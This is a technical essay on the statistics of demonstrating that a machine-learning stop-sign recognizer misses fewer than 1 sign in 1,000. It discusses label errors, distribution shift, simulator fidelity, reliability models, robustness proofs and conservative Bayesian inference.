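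The formula makes the cautious assumption that every wrong label hides a miss. Kläs and colleagues point out that the cases people find hard to label are often the ones a model gets wrong, so it would be unsafe to assume that the two kinds of error are unrelated. Suppose a trial includes 10,000 real signs, of which the labelers overlook 50. The recognizer misses 5 of the other 9,950, so its measured miss rate is 0.05%. If it found all 50 overlooked signs, its true miss rate is also 0.05%. If it missed all 50, perhaps because they were badly faded, its true miss rate is 0.55%, eleven times the measured rate.

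If wrong labels added half a percentage point to the measured miss rate, it would hardly matter for a recognizer with a claimed miss rate of 10%. For a claim of 0.1%, wrong labels can outnumber real misses, and the trial's result then reflects the labelers' mistakes as much as the recognizer's.

Checking only the recognizer's apparent misses will make this worse, because staff will remove the misses that turn out to be labeling mistakes but will never find a sign that both the labeler and the recognizer overlooked. The maker also needs to recheck a random sample of all the labels. To show with 95% confidence that at most 1 label in 10,000 is wrong, the maker would have to recheck about 30,000 labels and find no errors, according to the rule of three.

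Software can direct the checkers to suspicious labels. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) shows how to do this for traffic signs with confident learning, which identifies labels likely to be wrong so that people can check and correct them. Such tools reduce the error rate but are poor evidence that it is low. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) tested several on real mistakes in COCO. Ranking the detector's unmatched boxes by score gave the best balance between finding errors and avoiding false alarms. It found 51% of the label errors, and 38% of the boxes it flagged were real errors. Three specialized methods did worse.

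### Error rates in public test sets

Penquitt and colleagues also measured how many objects the labelers of four well-known image collections had overlooked. Experts reviewed 500 or 600 images from each. In COCO, Cityscapes and Pascal VOC, between 11% and 19% of visible objects had no label. In KITTI, a collection of street scenes, 41.5% had none, but this includes objects in regions that KITTI marks as "don't care". The team then had the images labeled again, with at least 11 people judging each object. The new labels still missed 4% to 12% of the objects.

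Most of the overlooked objects were small, partly hidden or in crowds. Even among objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class was fairly clear, the missing labels amounted to between 2.4% and 7.3% of the original number of labels. People who label whole approaches should do better, since they see each sign in dozens of frames, but their error rate would have to be at least 24 times lower to meet the stop-sign maker's bound.

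Changing the labels can change a detector's score a lot. One YOLOv8 model's mean average precision went from 51.7% to 47.8% on COCO, from 38.1% to 44.4% on Cityscapes and from 74.7% to 26.7% on KITTI. The models' ranking stayed largely the same, so the old labels may still be good enough for choosing between recognizers.

Labels for whole images have similar problems. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabeled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, the standard collection for programs that assign one class to each picture. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, and a third of the images showed objects of several classes. They had to revise their labeling instructions repeatedly as new borderline cases appeared, although they had expected that studying the known problems would let them write reliable instructions in advance. A maker should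 probably expect to revise its instructions for labeling stop signs too, for example when a sign is lying on the ground or faces another lane.

### How far accuracy falls on new data

The classic evidence that test scores do not carry over to new data also comes from ImageNet. Recht and colleagues collected a new test set, ImageNetV2, for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They followed the original procedure closely, but accuracy still fell by 11% to 14%, according to *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024).

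The 2024 paper attributes a substantial part of the fall in accuracy to a larger number of images with several valid labels, for which a reasonable answer can be marked wrong. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of ImageNetV2's 10,000 images have wrong labels. They find at least as many among 18,574 images from ObjectNet, a 2019 collection designed to control for biases such as familiar backgrounds. Measured accuracy can therefore fall because of the new labels as well as the model.

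Newer models still have trouble with new photographs. *SNAP* (2025) tested models on simple scenes with familiar objects, photographed under different camera settings. Only two models were about as accurate as on ImageNet, and the others lost 10% to 50%. Underexposed pictures caused more errors than overexposed ones. Labels again caused some of the loss, such as when the model called a cup a mug. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026), the hardest combination of objects and backgrounds lowered accuracy by about 7 percentage points compared with random combinations. The loss was smaller for models trained on more than ImageNet.

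These studies concern classifiers, but a recent driving experiment is closer to the stop-sign problem. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors only on clear daytime scenes from BDD100K, a large collection of driving recordings, then tested them on images of bad weather and darkness from another collection, ACDC. They scored the detectors by mean average precision with an overlap requirement of 0.5.

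| Condition | Fall in mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Fog | 0% to 3% |
| Snow | 16% to 24% |
| Rain | 19% to 35% |
| Night | 50% to 63% |

The night figures overstate the problem for common objects. The average gives equal weight to cars, buses, trucks and people, but the night images contained only 22 trucks, and each of the three YOLO models found five of them. For cars alone, the fall at night was 22% to 34%. For YOLO11m, the best detector in clear weather, recall fell at night from 76% to 60% for cars and from 55% to 36% for people.

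Mahin and colleagues measured clear-weather performance on BDD100K, so the drops in performance also reflect any other differences between the two datasets. The good results in fog suggest that these other differences were small. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) shows a similar pattern in example images, where a detector trained on Cityscapes did well on daylight city scenes from BDD100K but worse in darkness and glare.

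The problem did not show in the models' confidence scores. For the YOLO models, the average gap between confidence score and correctness stayed below 0.03 in every condition. That measure covers only the boxes a model reports, so a model can have accurate scores and still miss most of the trucks.

These percentages suggest that darkness most needs separate sampling, followed by rain, and that light fog may not need its own category. The stop-sign maker cannot multiply its miss rate by them, however, because they describe average precision on single images and because a sensible maker would include night scenes in its training data.

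### Simulators, test tracks and roads

Each kind of trial differs from real use in its own way. The table below draws partly on a comparison by Bloomfield and colleagues.

| Trial | Real parts | Main differences from use |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual | The model | Artificial images and sensor behavior; no bumps, wet equipment or temperature changes |
| Hardware in the loop | The model and the vehicle's computer | Images are still artificial, and the vehicle does not really move |
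| Test track | The whole vehicle and its surroundings | Few different signs, staged traffic |
| Public road | Everything | Routes, times and weather may differ from customers' |

Reweighting can help with the differences in the last row. It can't correct for artificial images, because no mix of simulated conditions contains real glare. Bloomfield and colleagues mention simulators with blocky objects, moving trees and unrealistically fast pedestrians. A recognizer that would work on the road may fail on these, or it may recognize a perfectly clean computer-drawn sign much more easily than a real one.

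They list poor fidelity as a defeater and suggest using several simulations of different fidelity, with focused trials where realism is lacking. The maker could put the same 100 signs through all four kinds of trial and find where the results change. If the recognizer finds a sign in the virtual trial but reports it too late on the vehicle's own computer, the problem is probably processing speed. If it fails only when the real camera is used, the likely cause is the simulated images.

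To measure the simulator's fidelity, the maker can recreate real approaches to signs and compare the results sign by sign. Comparing only the totals could mislead the maker. Suppose the recognizer misses 10 of 1,000 signs on the road and 10 of their 1,000 simulated copies. The miss rates are equal, but if only two signs are missed in both, the simulator reproduces few of the real causes of failure.

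The dangerous disagreement is a sign that the recognizer misses on the road but finds in the simulator. If this happens with probability d, then

P(miss on the road) ≤ P(miss in the simulator) + d.

This has the same form as the correction for wrong labels, because an unrealistic simulation also hides misses. To show with 95% confidence that d is at most 0.0005, the maker would need about 5,990 matched pairs without such a disagreement. That requires twice as many real approaches as testing the 1-in-1,000 claim directly. Simulated approaches are therefore a poor substitute for road trials in the final count, though they are more useful during development.

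### Estimating performance situation by situation

Customers' vehicles are the best source of data on real use. A maker can run a recognizer in "shadow mode", where it processes the camera's images but does not control the vehicle. Salako and Muhammad describe logging the software version, sensor data and driving conditions for each decision, so that people can establish the ground truth later. This can be difficult if the system's braking changes what happens next, because analysts then have to simulate what would have happened if it had not braked. The ground truth is easier to establish for stop signs, because the sign is there whether or not the vehicle brakes.

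Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, present a method for turning such data into separate estimates for each situation. The engineer chooses a few properties of the surroundings, such as weather and time of day, and treats every combination as a situation with its own constant failure rate. After r successes and f failures in a situation, the estimated chance of success is

(r + 2a) / (r + f + 2)

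where a is the success rate assumed before any data, normally 0.5. CUBICS also reports an "uncertainty" of 2/(r + f + 2), which shrinks as observations accumulate. It then weights the estimates by how often each situation occurs, while carrying the uncertainty about those frequencies into the overall result.

Herd and colleagues first tried the method on simulated data with eight situations and known failure rates. After 5,000 rounds, the estimates had approached the true rates. They then applied the method to a YOLOv12 detector, using BDD100K's validation images in place of field data. These are some of the results for people.

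| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Foggy dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The overall recall hides the poor result in fog at dawn or dusk. Changing a from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the foggy estimate only from 0.217 to 0.283, so the conclusion does not depend on the prior. Herd and colleagues say the result would justify restricting use in such conditions or collecting more data. If the 22 observations were independent, they would be strong evidence of a real weakness, with a 95% upper bound on recall of about 0.42. But several of the people may have appeared in the same image, which would make the evidence weaker.

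The method is harder to apply to a very low failure rate. When a is 0.5, the formula in effect adds one imaginary failure to every situation. A situation with 1,000 successes and no failures has an estimated failure probability of 1 in 1,002, which is an average, not a 95% bound. Five properties with three values each make 243 situations. If all were equally common, the maker would need about 243,000 approaches without a miss to lower the overall estimate to 1 in 1,000. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that the number of situations can grow very quickly and suggest grouping them in a hierarchy.

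The vehicle may also be unsure which situation it is in, so CUBICS divides each observation among the possible situations. If the system is 80% sure that it is raining, a miss adds 0.8 of a failure to the rainy situation and 0.2 to the dry one. Herd and colleagues tested the effect of assigning observations to the wrong situation by moving some from clear days into rarer situations. This made the estimates for the rare situations too favorable, especially where there was little data, but the team considered the method robust to moderate errors.

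Dividing the observations in this way calls for more caution when one situation is rare, as in the night-rain example. Suppose the first customer's vehicles make 10,000 approaches, of which 100 are in night rain, and miss 8 signs there and 2 elsewhere. Suppose also that the system is always 80% sure of the correct situation. The method then assigns 2,060 approaches and 6.8 misses to night rain, because each of the 9,900 other approaches contributes a fifth of an approach. The estimated miss rate in night rain is 0.33% instead of 8%. The overall rate for this customer is still right, but reweighting for the second customer, with 10% night rain, would give about 0.07% instead of 0.8%. The maker can avoid most of this error by using clocks and weather records to establish the conditions afterwards. It can leave out approaches it cannot classify, provided it checks that they do not include an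 unusual share of the misses.

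## Using evidence from development

The maker of the stop-sign recognizer has data inventories, training logs and test scores before the first trial approach. An assessor can use this evidence to set her prior, but much of it is about the conditions for building a good recognizer, not how often the finished one misses a sign.

### What each kind of evidence supports

Bloomfield and colleagues start with the choice of algorithm. Published results and operating experience can support the claim that a certain type of network can learn to find stop signs. This evidence is weak support for claims about a particular trained model, because the same type of network will perform badly if trained on poor images.

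An inventory of the training data can support the claim that the data included enough examples of every condition in the operating domain. However, the number of images overstates how much the network could learn from them. At 50 km/h the camera takes about 29 useful frames per approach to a sign, so 100,000 images may come from fewer than 3,500 approaches and show only a few hundred different signs. A better inventory counts signs and breaks them down by place, weather and light, although it still omits any condition that nobody anticipated.

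Curation means selecting, cleaning and dividing the data. Curation and the labeling records should support the claims that the labels are right and that the test images are independent of the training images. If the maker assigns frames to the two sets at random, the test images won't be independent, because the training set will contain near-copies of almost every test frame, taken during the same approach to a sign. The network can then score well by memorizing individual signs. The maker should instead keep all the images of a sign in the same set.

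A network can also score well by relying on the wrong feature. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks around lesions that doctors had judged cancerous. Bloomfield and colleagues list irrelevant features and data poisoning as defeaters. To poison the data, an attacker might plant training images that teach the network to ignore any stop sign with a yellow sticker. Ordinary test images would not reveal this because none of them has the sticker.

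Evidence about training should show that the maker defined a sound process, that competent staff followed it and that it produced the intended result. An audit can rule out known mistakes, such as training for so long that the network fits its training images at the expense of new ones, but it can't show that a properly trained network is good enough. Evidence about tools has a similar limit. Engineers can use formal methods to check that a machine-learning library computes what its designers intended, but a network that runs on correct software may still be badly trained.

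Results on generic image collections such as COCO are the furthest from the vehicle's task, and Bloomfield and colleagues discount them because the images are unlikely to represent the sensor's environment. COCO consists largely of photographs that people posted online, not frames from a moving car. The results can still support a claim that the maker could later retrain the network for a different vehicle or environment.

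### The Liverpool reliability model

None of this evidence directly gives a failure probability. A team led from the University of Liverpool has tried to calculate one from development data. The exact formula is an integral over every possible input, which nobody can evaluate for images. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, replaced it with a sum over small regions, or cells, of the input space, and Dong and colleagues developed the method further:

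λ = Σᵢ Opᵢ λᵢ

Here Opᵢ is the probability that an input in use falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the share of that cell that the model misclassifies.

The engineer first chooses the size of the cells. An image is a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value, and the distance between two images is the largest difference in any one pixel value. The engineer assumes that images with different true labels are at least 2r apart, so a cell with a radius smaller than r has only one true label. The engineer estimates r from the closest pair of images in the dataset that have different labels.

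The engineer estimates Opᵢ, the share of use that falls in cell i, with kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on every data point and averages the bumps. Multiplying the height of the resulting surface at the cell's center by the cell's volume gives the estimate.

To estimate λᵢ, the engineer generates random inputs inside the cell and counts how many the model gets wrong. If the cell contains labeled data, their label serves as the true label for these inputs. If those labels conflict, the method cautiously counts the whole cell as misclassified. If the cell has no labeled data, the model's most common output there serves as the true label.

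For a miniature example, suppose a recognizer only ever receives slight variations of three photographs, each with its own cell.

| Cell | Share of use | Share misclassified | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sign in daylight | 90% | 0.01% | 0.009% |
| Sign in shade | 9% | 0.2% | 0.018% |
| Sign in glare | 1% | 5% | 0.050% |

The products add up to 0.077%, or about 1 failure in 1,300 images. Most of it comes from glare, although glare is rare.

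The method also carries forward the uncertainty in each estimate. If the estimates are independent, the variance of each product is

E[λᵢ]² V[Opᵢ] + E[Opᵢ]² V[λᵢ] + V[Opᵢ] V[λᵢ]

where E is the estimate and V its variance. Suppose the two figures for glare have standard errors of 0.3 and 1 percentage points, and the other figures are exact. The standard error of the total is then 0.018 points, and the 95% upper bound is 0.107%. The estimate is below 1 in 1,000, but the bound is not.

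This approach lets the engineer run far more tests without paying for more labels, because one labeled image provides the correct answer for any number of its variations.

### Comparing the estimates with test errors

Dong and colleagues first tried the method on a problem from a Siemens Mobility challenge, in which points in a square each have one of two labels. They divided the square into 62,500 cells. They also used two other artificial sets of points and two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small color pictures of ten kinds of object). For the images, they compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which uses pictures altered to fool the network.

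| Data | Test error | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Sparse points | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Dense points | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| MNIST, ordinary training | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.28% | 9.7% |

The method assumes that the dataset represents real use. If the test data also represent real use, the test error directly estimates the failure probability, and the two columns should roughly agree, but they don't. A failure probability of 0.047% would mean about 5 errors on MNIST's 10,000 test images, but the network made 235. Zhao and colleagues' earlier version of the method gave 3.65% for a network with the same test error, 77 times the later figure.

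The labels of empty cells are one likely cause of the low estimates for the artificial points. If the model gets an entire empty cell wrong, the method takes the wrong answer as the true label and counts the cell as perfect. The gap is largest for the sparse points, as expected if empty cells were the cause. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this labeling is unsafe where a model does very badly, and suggest paying people to label such regions.

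For images, the method appears to count common inputs twice. It samples the dataset at random, so common kinds of image already appear more often, and then it gives them more weight. Suppose 90% of images are easy, with a 0.1% error rate, and 10% are hard, with a 5% error rate, so the true failure probability is 0.59%. If each easy image in the sample also gets nine times the weight of a hard one, the estimate falls to 0.16%.

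The high estimates for CIFAR-10 probably have another cause, which is the method's assumption that every input in a cell is equally likely. Because of this assumption, most of the images it tests have random noise in every pixel. Real cameras rarely produce such images. A shadow or a raindrop, for example, changes many neighboring pixels together. The choice of variations can even change which of two models appears more reliable. Adversarial training nearly doubled the test error on CIFAR-10 but cut the estimated failure probability by more than two thirds.

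The published confidence bounds are also doubtful. For the Siemens points, Dong and colleagues report an estimate of 0.4891%, a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5% upper bound of 0.4899%. With that variance, their formula gives an upper bound of 0.88%. The published bound is right only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation. Even the 0.88% bound is less than half the test error.

The method did better on a medical decision tree with only 11 inputs, where its result agreed with an estimate from 100,000 random samples. It has the most difficulty with images.

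### Why images strain the model's assumptions

The distance between the closest differently labeled images can shrink but not increase as a dataset grows, so the estimate of r tends to be too high. For some tasks there may be no useful r. For example, a picture of a stop sign disappearing into fog can differ by only a few levels of gray from a picture of the same road without the sign.

There are also far too many cells to test. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and splitting each pixel's range into just two parts gives 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶. Dong and colleagues therefore test only regions around images derived from the dataset, which leaves out any kind of input that the dataset lacks. Zhao and colleagues suggest testing the cells most common in use first, stopping when they cover, say, 99% of use, and counting the rest as failures. This is safe, but the untested 1% alone would be ten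 times the stop-sign maker's bound.

Density estimates are least accurate where data are scarce, which is where a recognizer is most likely to fail. Even in the Siemens square, the standard deviation of each bump was 50 times the width of a cell, so the estimate could not show whether one cell was much more common than its neighbor. For images, Dong and colleagues first compress each picture to 8 or 16 numbers, using a network trained to rebuild the picture from them. In their study of an underwater robot, the rebuilt pictures kept the main objects but blurred the background. A stop sign 80 meters away might well be blurred in the same way.

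They also tested a small ground robot that recognizes five traffic signs, including stop signs. Their model covers only classification, and they leave object location, detection timing and tracking to future work. A claim that the recognizer reports a sign before the last stopping point depends on all three.

### What a robustness proof establishes

Random sampling can miss a rare failure inside a cell, but a formal proof covers every point in a region. A proof of local robustness shows that changing each pixel of a particular image by up to ε cannot change the network's output. It does not show that the output is correct. Dong and colleagues point out that a program that answers "dog" to everything is perfectly robust. If the network's label for the original image is correct and remains correct throughout the region, the proof rules out every misclassification there.

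An engineer could use such proofs in the Liverpool model by counting the proven part of each cell as correct and the rest as misclassified. This would achieve almost nothing for images, because in many dimensions a slightly smaller region has a far smaller volume. In MNIST's 784 dimensions, a proof that reaches 99% of a cell's radius covers 0.99⁷⁸⁴ of its volume, or about 0.04%.

A failed proof does not show whether a network's errors are negligible or serious. Dong and colleagues applied a verification program to one cell from MNIST and one from CIFAR-10, and it could not verify either. By their sampling estimate, the ordinarily trained network misclassified about 6 in 10¹⁹ points in the MNIST cell and 42% of those in the CIFAR-10 cell.

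Proof results also vary widely between networks that seem equally good. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, such as the initial weights. They stopped training each network once it reached 99.4% accuracy, then tried to prove its robustness on 100 test images, allowing up to five minutes per image.

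With ε at 0.007, less than 2 of the 256 levels of gray, they succeeded for 54.3% of images on average. The standard deviation between networks was 28.9 percentage points, compared with 0.057 for accuracy. Small increases in ε also lowered the average, from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008.

Choosing the network with the most proofs may not help on new images. Le and Cao split the images in half and compared each network's results on the two halves. The correlation was always at least 0.97 for MNIST but fell as low as 0.31 for pictures of frost on Mars. They also cite a benchmark designed to expose rounding errors in verification programs, on which 3% of the verdicts were wrong. That error rate would seriously undermine a claim about 1 failure in 1,000.

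### What a generalization bound establishes

A generalization bound is a mathematical guarantee that a network's error rate on new inputs exceeds its error rate on the training data by no more than a certain amount. A tight bound would be very useful because the maker could calculate it without a separate test, but it is difficult to obtain because training selects the network to suit the data. The same problem arises when a maker picks one of 20 fixed candidates by its test results, and each candidate then needs 5,989 approaches without a miss.

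Each doubling of the number of candidates adds 693 approaches. Training in effect chooses among all the networks that different weights could produce. Dong and colleagues' MNIST network is tiny by current standards, with 203,530 weights, but at 32 bits each, those weights allow 2 to the power of 6.5 million possible versions. By this reasoning, a stop-sign recognizer of the same size would need to recognize the sign correctly on every one of about 4.5 billion independent training approaches to guarantee a failure probability of 1 in 1,000.

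A standard version of the bound allows for errors on the training data:

error on new inputs ≤ training error + √[(b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

Here b is the number of bits needed to describe the network, n is the number of training examples, and 1 − δ is the confidence. The MNIST network had a training error of 0.51% on 60,000 images, which gives a bound of 614% at 95% confidence. This bound is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%. By comparison, the network's 235 errors on 10,000 separate test images support an upper bound of about 2.6%.

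Researchers can lower this bound by compressing the network, which reduces b. To reach 10%, they would have to describe the network in about 1,550 bits, or less than 200 bytes. More refined formulas allow longer descriptions, but a bound of 10% is still 100 times too high for the stop-sign claim. These bounds also assume that new inputs come from the same source as the training data, so they do not cover a change of country or camera.

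### Equal test scores, different behavior

A separate test set gives a much better bound, but that bound too applies only to inputs like those in the set. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on such a test but behave differently on other inputs. To find out how common this is, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same data with different random seeds. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger model pretrained on a much bigger collection of images. They tested both on ordinary ImageNet images, on badly corrupted versions of those images, and on ObjectNet's unusual views of familiar objects. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

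| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies of ResNet-50 were almost equally accurate on ordinary images, but their accuracy varied about 20 times as much on pixelated ones. Their accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict which copy would do best on the corrupted ones. On average, two copies disagreed on about 16% of ordinary images and 51% of ObjectNet images.

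Pixelation lowered average accuracy from 76% to 20%, a far larger drop than an unlucky seed caused. A maker should therefore worry first about whether its training data cover the conditions of use. But a difference of 2 percentage points between copies trained with different seeds also matters, because it is 20 times the maximum failure rate in the stop-sign claim.

D'Amour and colleagues found a similar effect in ten networks that detect eye disease in pictures of the retina. Performance varied more among the networks on pictures from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test. The scores of two networks matched the frequency of disease about equally well for familiar cameras, but differed noticeably in how they matched it for the new one. A maker that changes the vehicle's camera could face the same problem, even if the recognizer's scores were reliable before.

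The trained model depends on chance in both the random seed and the sampling of the training data. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) explains that a different sample of training data would also have produced a different model.

Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, calculate how variation between seeds affects claims that one medical-imaging model is better than another. They add the variance between seeds to the sampling variance. A larger test set reduces only the sampling variance. If each model's score has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point between seeds, the observed difference must be at least 1.645 × √2, or 2.3 points, to support a claim of superiority, even with an unlimited test set. In their simulations, it generally had to be more than 3 points. Their figure of 1 point comes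 from studies with small test sets, in which the variation ranged from 0.2 to 2.4 points. They expect less variation on larger test sets.

If the maker installs the exact network it tested, the test results already reflect that network's random seed. Variation between seeds matters when the evidence comes from an earlier version or when the maker retrains the network after the test. Evidence that the training process usually produces good recognizers is then only indirect evidence about the new one.

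### How strong a prior the evidence can justify

Dong and colleagues intend their model to supply a prior. Since its estimate for MNIST is about 50 times lower than the test error, an assessor should not rely on the model for a bound of 1 in 1,000. It may still help the maker decide which conditions to work on, such as glare in the three-cell example.

Audits of data, staff and tools are also hard to turn into a probability. The assessor would need to know how often recognizers with clean audits meet such a bound, and Bloomfield and colleagues give no figures for this. An audit is more useful for justifying the assumptions behind other evidence, such as the assumption that the test labels are correct.

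A maker could build the missing record from its own products. Suppose it has made ten earlier recognizers by the same process, and extensive trials later showed that all ten met the bound. The rule for counting successes then gives 95% confidence that at least 74% of recognizers from this process meet the bound, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. An assessor could reasonably start out about 74% sure that the new one meets it too. If one of the ten had failed, that figure would be 61%. Raising it to 90% would take 29 successes with no failures.

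This reasoning depends on the new recognizer being a random draw from the same process, so a new camera or a different network design would weaken it. Training ten copies with different seeds would not adequately replace ten separate products, because a flaw in the shared data or labels would affect every copy.

The most direct development evidence is a test on recorded approaches that the maker did not use for training or for choosing the model. If the recognizer finds the sign in all 598 approaches, the result supports a bound of 1 in 200 on the probability of a miss in the conditions recorded. The assessor can use this bound in her prior after allowing for differences from real use, as long as she does not also count the same approaches as trials.

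Development evidence might justify being 70% sure that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000. But it gives the assessor little basis for dividing the other 30% among higher failure probabilities, and that division can strongly affect how much her confidence should rise after a successful trial.

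## Combining development evidence with trial results

Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor who is 70% sure of the 1-in-1,000 bound combine that belief with trial results. She doesn't have to guess how to divide the other 30%, because the method uses the most pessimistic assumptions about everything she can't justify.

### Updating on a trial without a miss

To apply Bayes' theorem, the assessor multiplies her prior belief in each possible failure probability by the chance that a recognizer with that probability would produce the observed result, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. A recognizer with failure probability x has a chance of (1 − x)ⁿ of completing n approaches without a miss.

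Suppose she assigns her 70% to a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other 30% to 1 in 10. A recognizer that misses 1 sign in 10 would almost never find 100 in a row, so after 100 approaches without a miss she is more than 99.99% sure of the claim. If she had assigned the 30% to a failure probability just above 1 in 1,000 instead, the same trial would raise her confidence only to 72%, because a recognizer with that failure rate still has a 90% chance of finding all 100 signs.

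In general, if F is her prior distribution over the failure probability X, her confidence in a bound p after n approaches without a miss is

P(X ≤ p) = ∫₀ᵖ (1 − x)ⁿ dF(x) / ∫₀¹ (1 − x)ⁿ dF(x).

She needs the whole of F to use this formula. Statisticians often choose a standard curve for F that makes the calculation easy. The uniform prior treats all failure probabilities from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and under it the maker needs 2,994 approaches without a miss for 95% confidence in the 1-in-1,000 bound. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice when little is known beforehand, gives more weight to values near 0, so the maker needs only about 1,920. An assessor who used the uniform prior would be 85% sure of the bound after those 1,920 approaches.

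Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that a complete prior usually contains assumptions that the assessor's evidence does not justify. These assumptions matter little when a trial produces many failures, because the data soon outweigh them, but they can largely determine the conclusion when it produces few or none.

### The least favorable prior

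In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor specifies only part of a prior. She states her confidence θ that the failure probability is at most ε, a stricter bound than the bound p that the maker wants to claim. Zhao and colleagues interpret ε as the engineering goal, the failure probability the developers were trying to reach. Infinitely many priors fit this statement, and the method finds the one that leaves her least confident in the bound p after the trial.

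For a trial without a miss, the worst prior follows from the fact that better recognizers are more likely to have clean records. The assessor must place a weight of θ somewhere between 0 and ε. To give the claim as little help as possible, she places it all at ε, where a clean record is least likely. The remaining 1 − θ must go above ε. Any of it between ε and p would support the claim, so she places it all above p, and only just above, where a bad recognizer has the best chance of getting through the trial. Her confidence is then

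θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Setting this equal to the required confidence c and solving for n gives the length of the trial:

n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / ln[(1 − ε) / (1 − p)].

For the stop-sign claim, p is 0.001 and c is 0.95. Suppose the engineering goal was ten times stricter, so that ε is 0.0001.

| Prior confidence in 1 in 10,000 | Approaches without a miss needed |
|---|---|
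| 90% | 830 |
| 70% | 2,329 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

The calculation without a prior required 2,995 trials. Development evidence therefore reduces the number of trials only if it makes the assessor at least 56% sure that the recognizer meets the stricter goal. Below that, the conservative method requires more trials, because an assessor who thinks most recognizers like this one are bad needs more evidence to believe that one that passed is good.

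The worst prior shows how low an assessor's confidence could be without contradicting her beliefs, which here are the single statement about θ and ε. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, explain that this prior does not represent what she believes. It allows only two miss rates, exactly 1 sign in 10,000 and slightly more than 1 in 1,000, and nobody believes that a recognizer must have one or the other.

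### Bounds that no trial can support

This prior statement cannot support a bound below ε, however long the trial. Suppose the maker wants to claim no more than 1 miss in 20,000. The assessor has said only that she is 90% sure of 1 in 10,000 or better, which is consistent with a prior that puts zero probability on anything better than 1 in 10,000. No number of successes can raise a probability of zero, so her guaranteed confidence in the new claim stays at zero.

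Bounds slightly above ε are possible but require many approaches. At a θ of 90%, a bound of 1.1 misses in 10,000 requires about 75,000 approaches, compared with 27,000 in the calculation without a prior.

The same limit applies to the assessor who is 70% sure of 1 in 1,000 and can't say anything about stricter levels. For her, ε equals p. The worst prior puts 70% of its probability at 1 in 1,000 and 30% just above it. Since a trial cannot distinguish the two, her guaranteed confidence never rises above 70%. To benefit from the trial, she needs reason to believe that the recognizer is clearly better than the claim requires.

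More detailed beliefs can remove the limit. Suppose her 90% confidence includes 30% confidence that the recognizer misses at most 1 sign in 100,000. She can then support the claim of 1 in 20,000 after about 91,000 approaches without a miss, which is still more than the 60,000 needed without a prior.

### Figures for whole vehicles

The reduction in testing can be much larger when testing is expensive. Zhao and colleagues applied the method to the claim that an autonomous vehicle causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, with a goal 100 times stricter than the claim. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the vehicle meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death, while one who is only 10% sure needs 476 million, compared with RAND's figure of 275 million.

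The 90% is a strong belief about a vehicle that has not yet driven on public roads. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this belief could come from a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, such as one that brings the vehicle to a safe stop, because engineers can verify such a subsystem by conventional methods. The stop-sign recognizer contains no such subsystem, so its maker would have more trouble defending a 90% belief.

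### A conservative prior for one question can be optimistic for another

The worst prior depends on what the assessor wants to know. Suppose that after 100 approaches without a miss, she wants the expected failure probability rather than her confidence in a bound. If she is 90% sure of 1 in 10,000 and reuses the prior from the table, she gets about 1 in 5,500. But a recognizer that fails much more often than once in 1,000 approaches would raise this average more, even though it is less likely to get through the trial without a miss. The worst prior for this question puts the remaining 10% near 1 in 95, which gives an expected failure probability of about 1 in 2,000.

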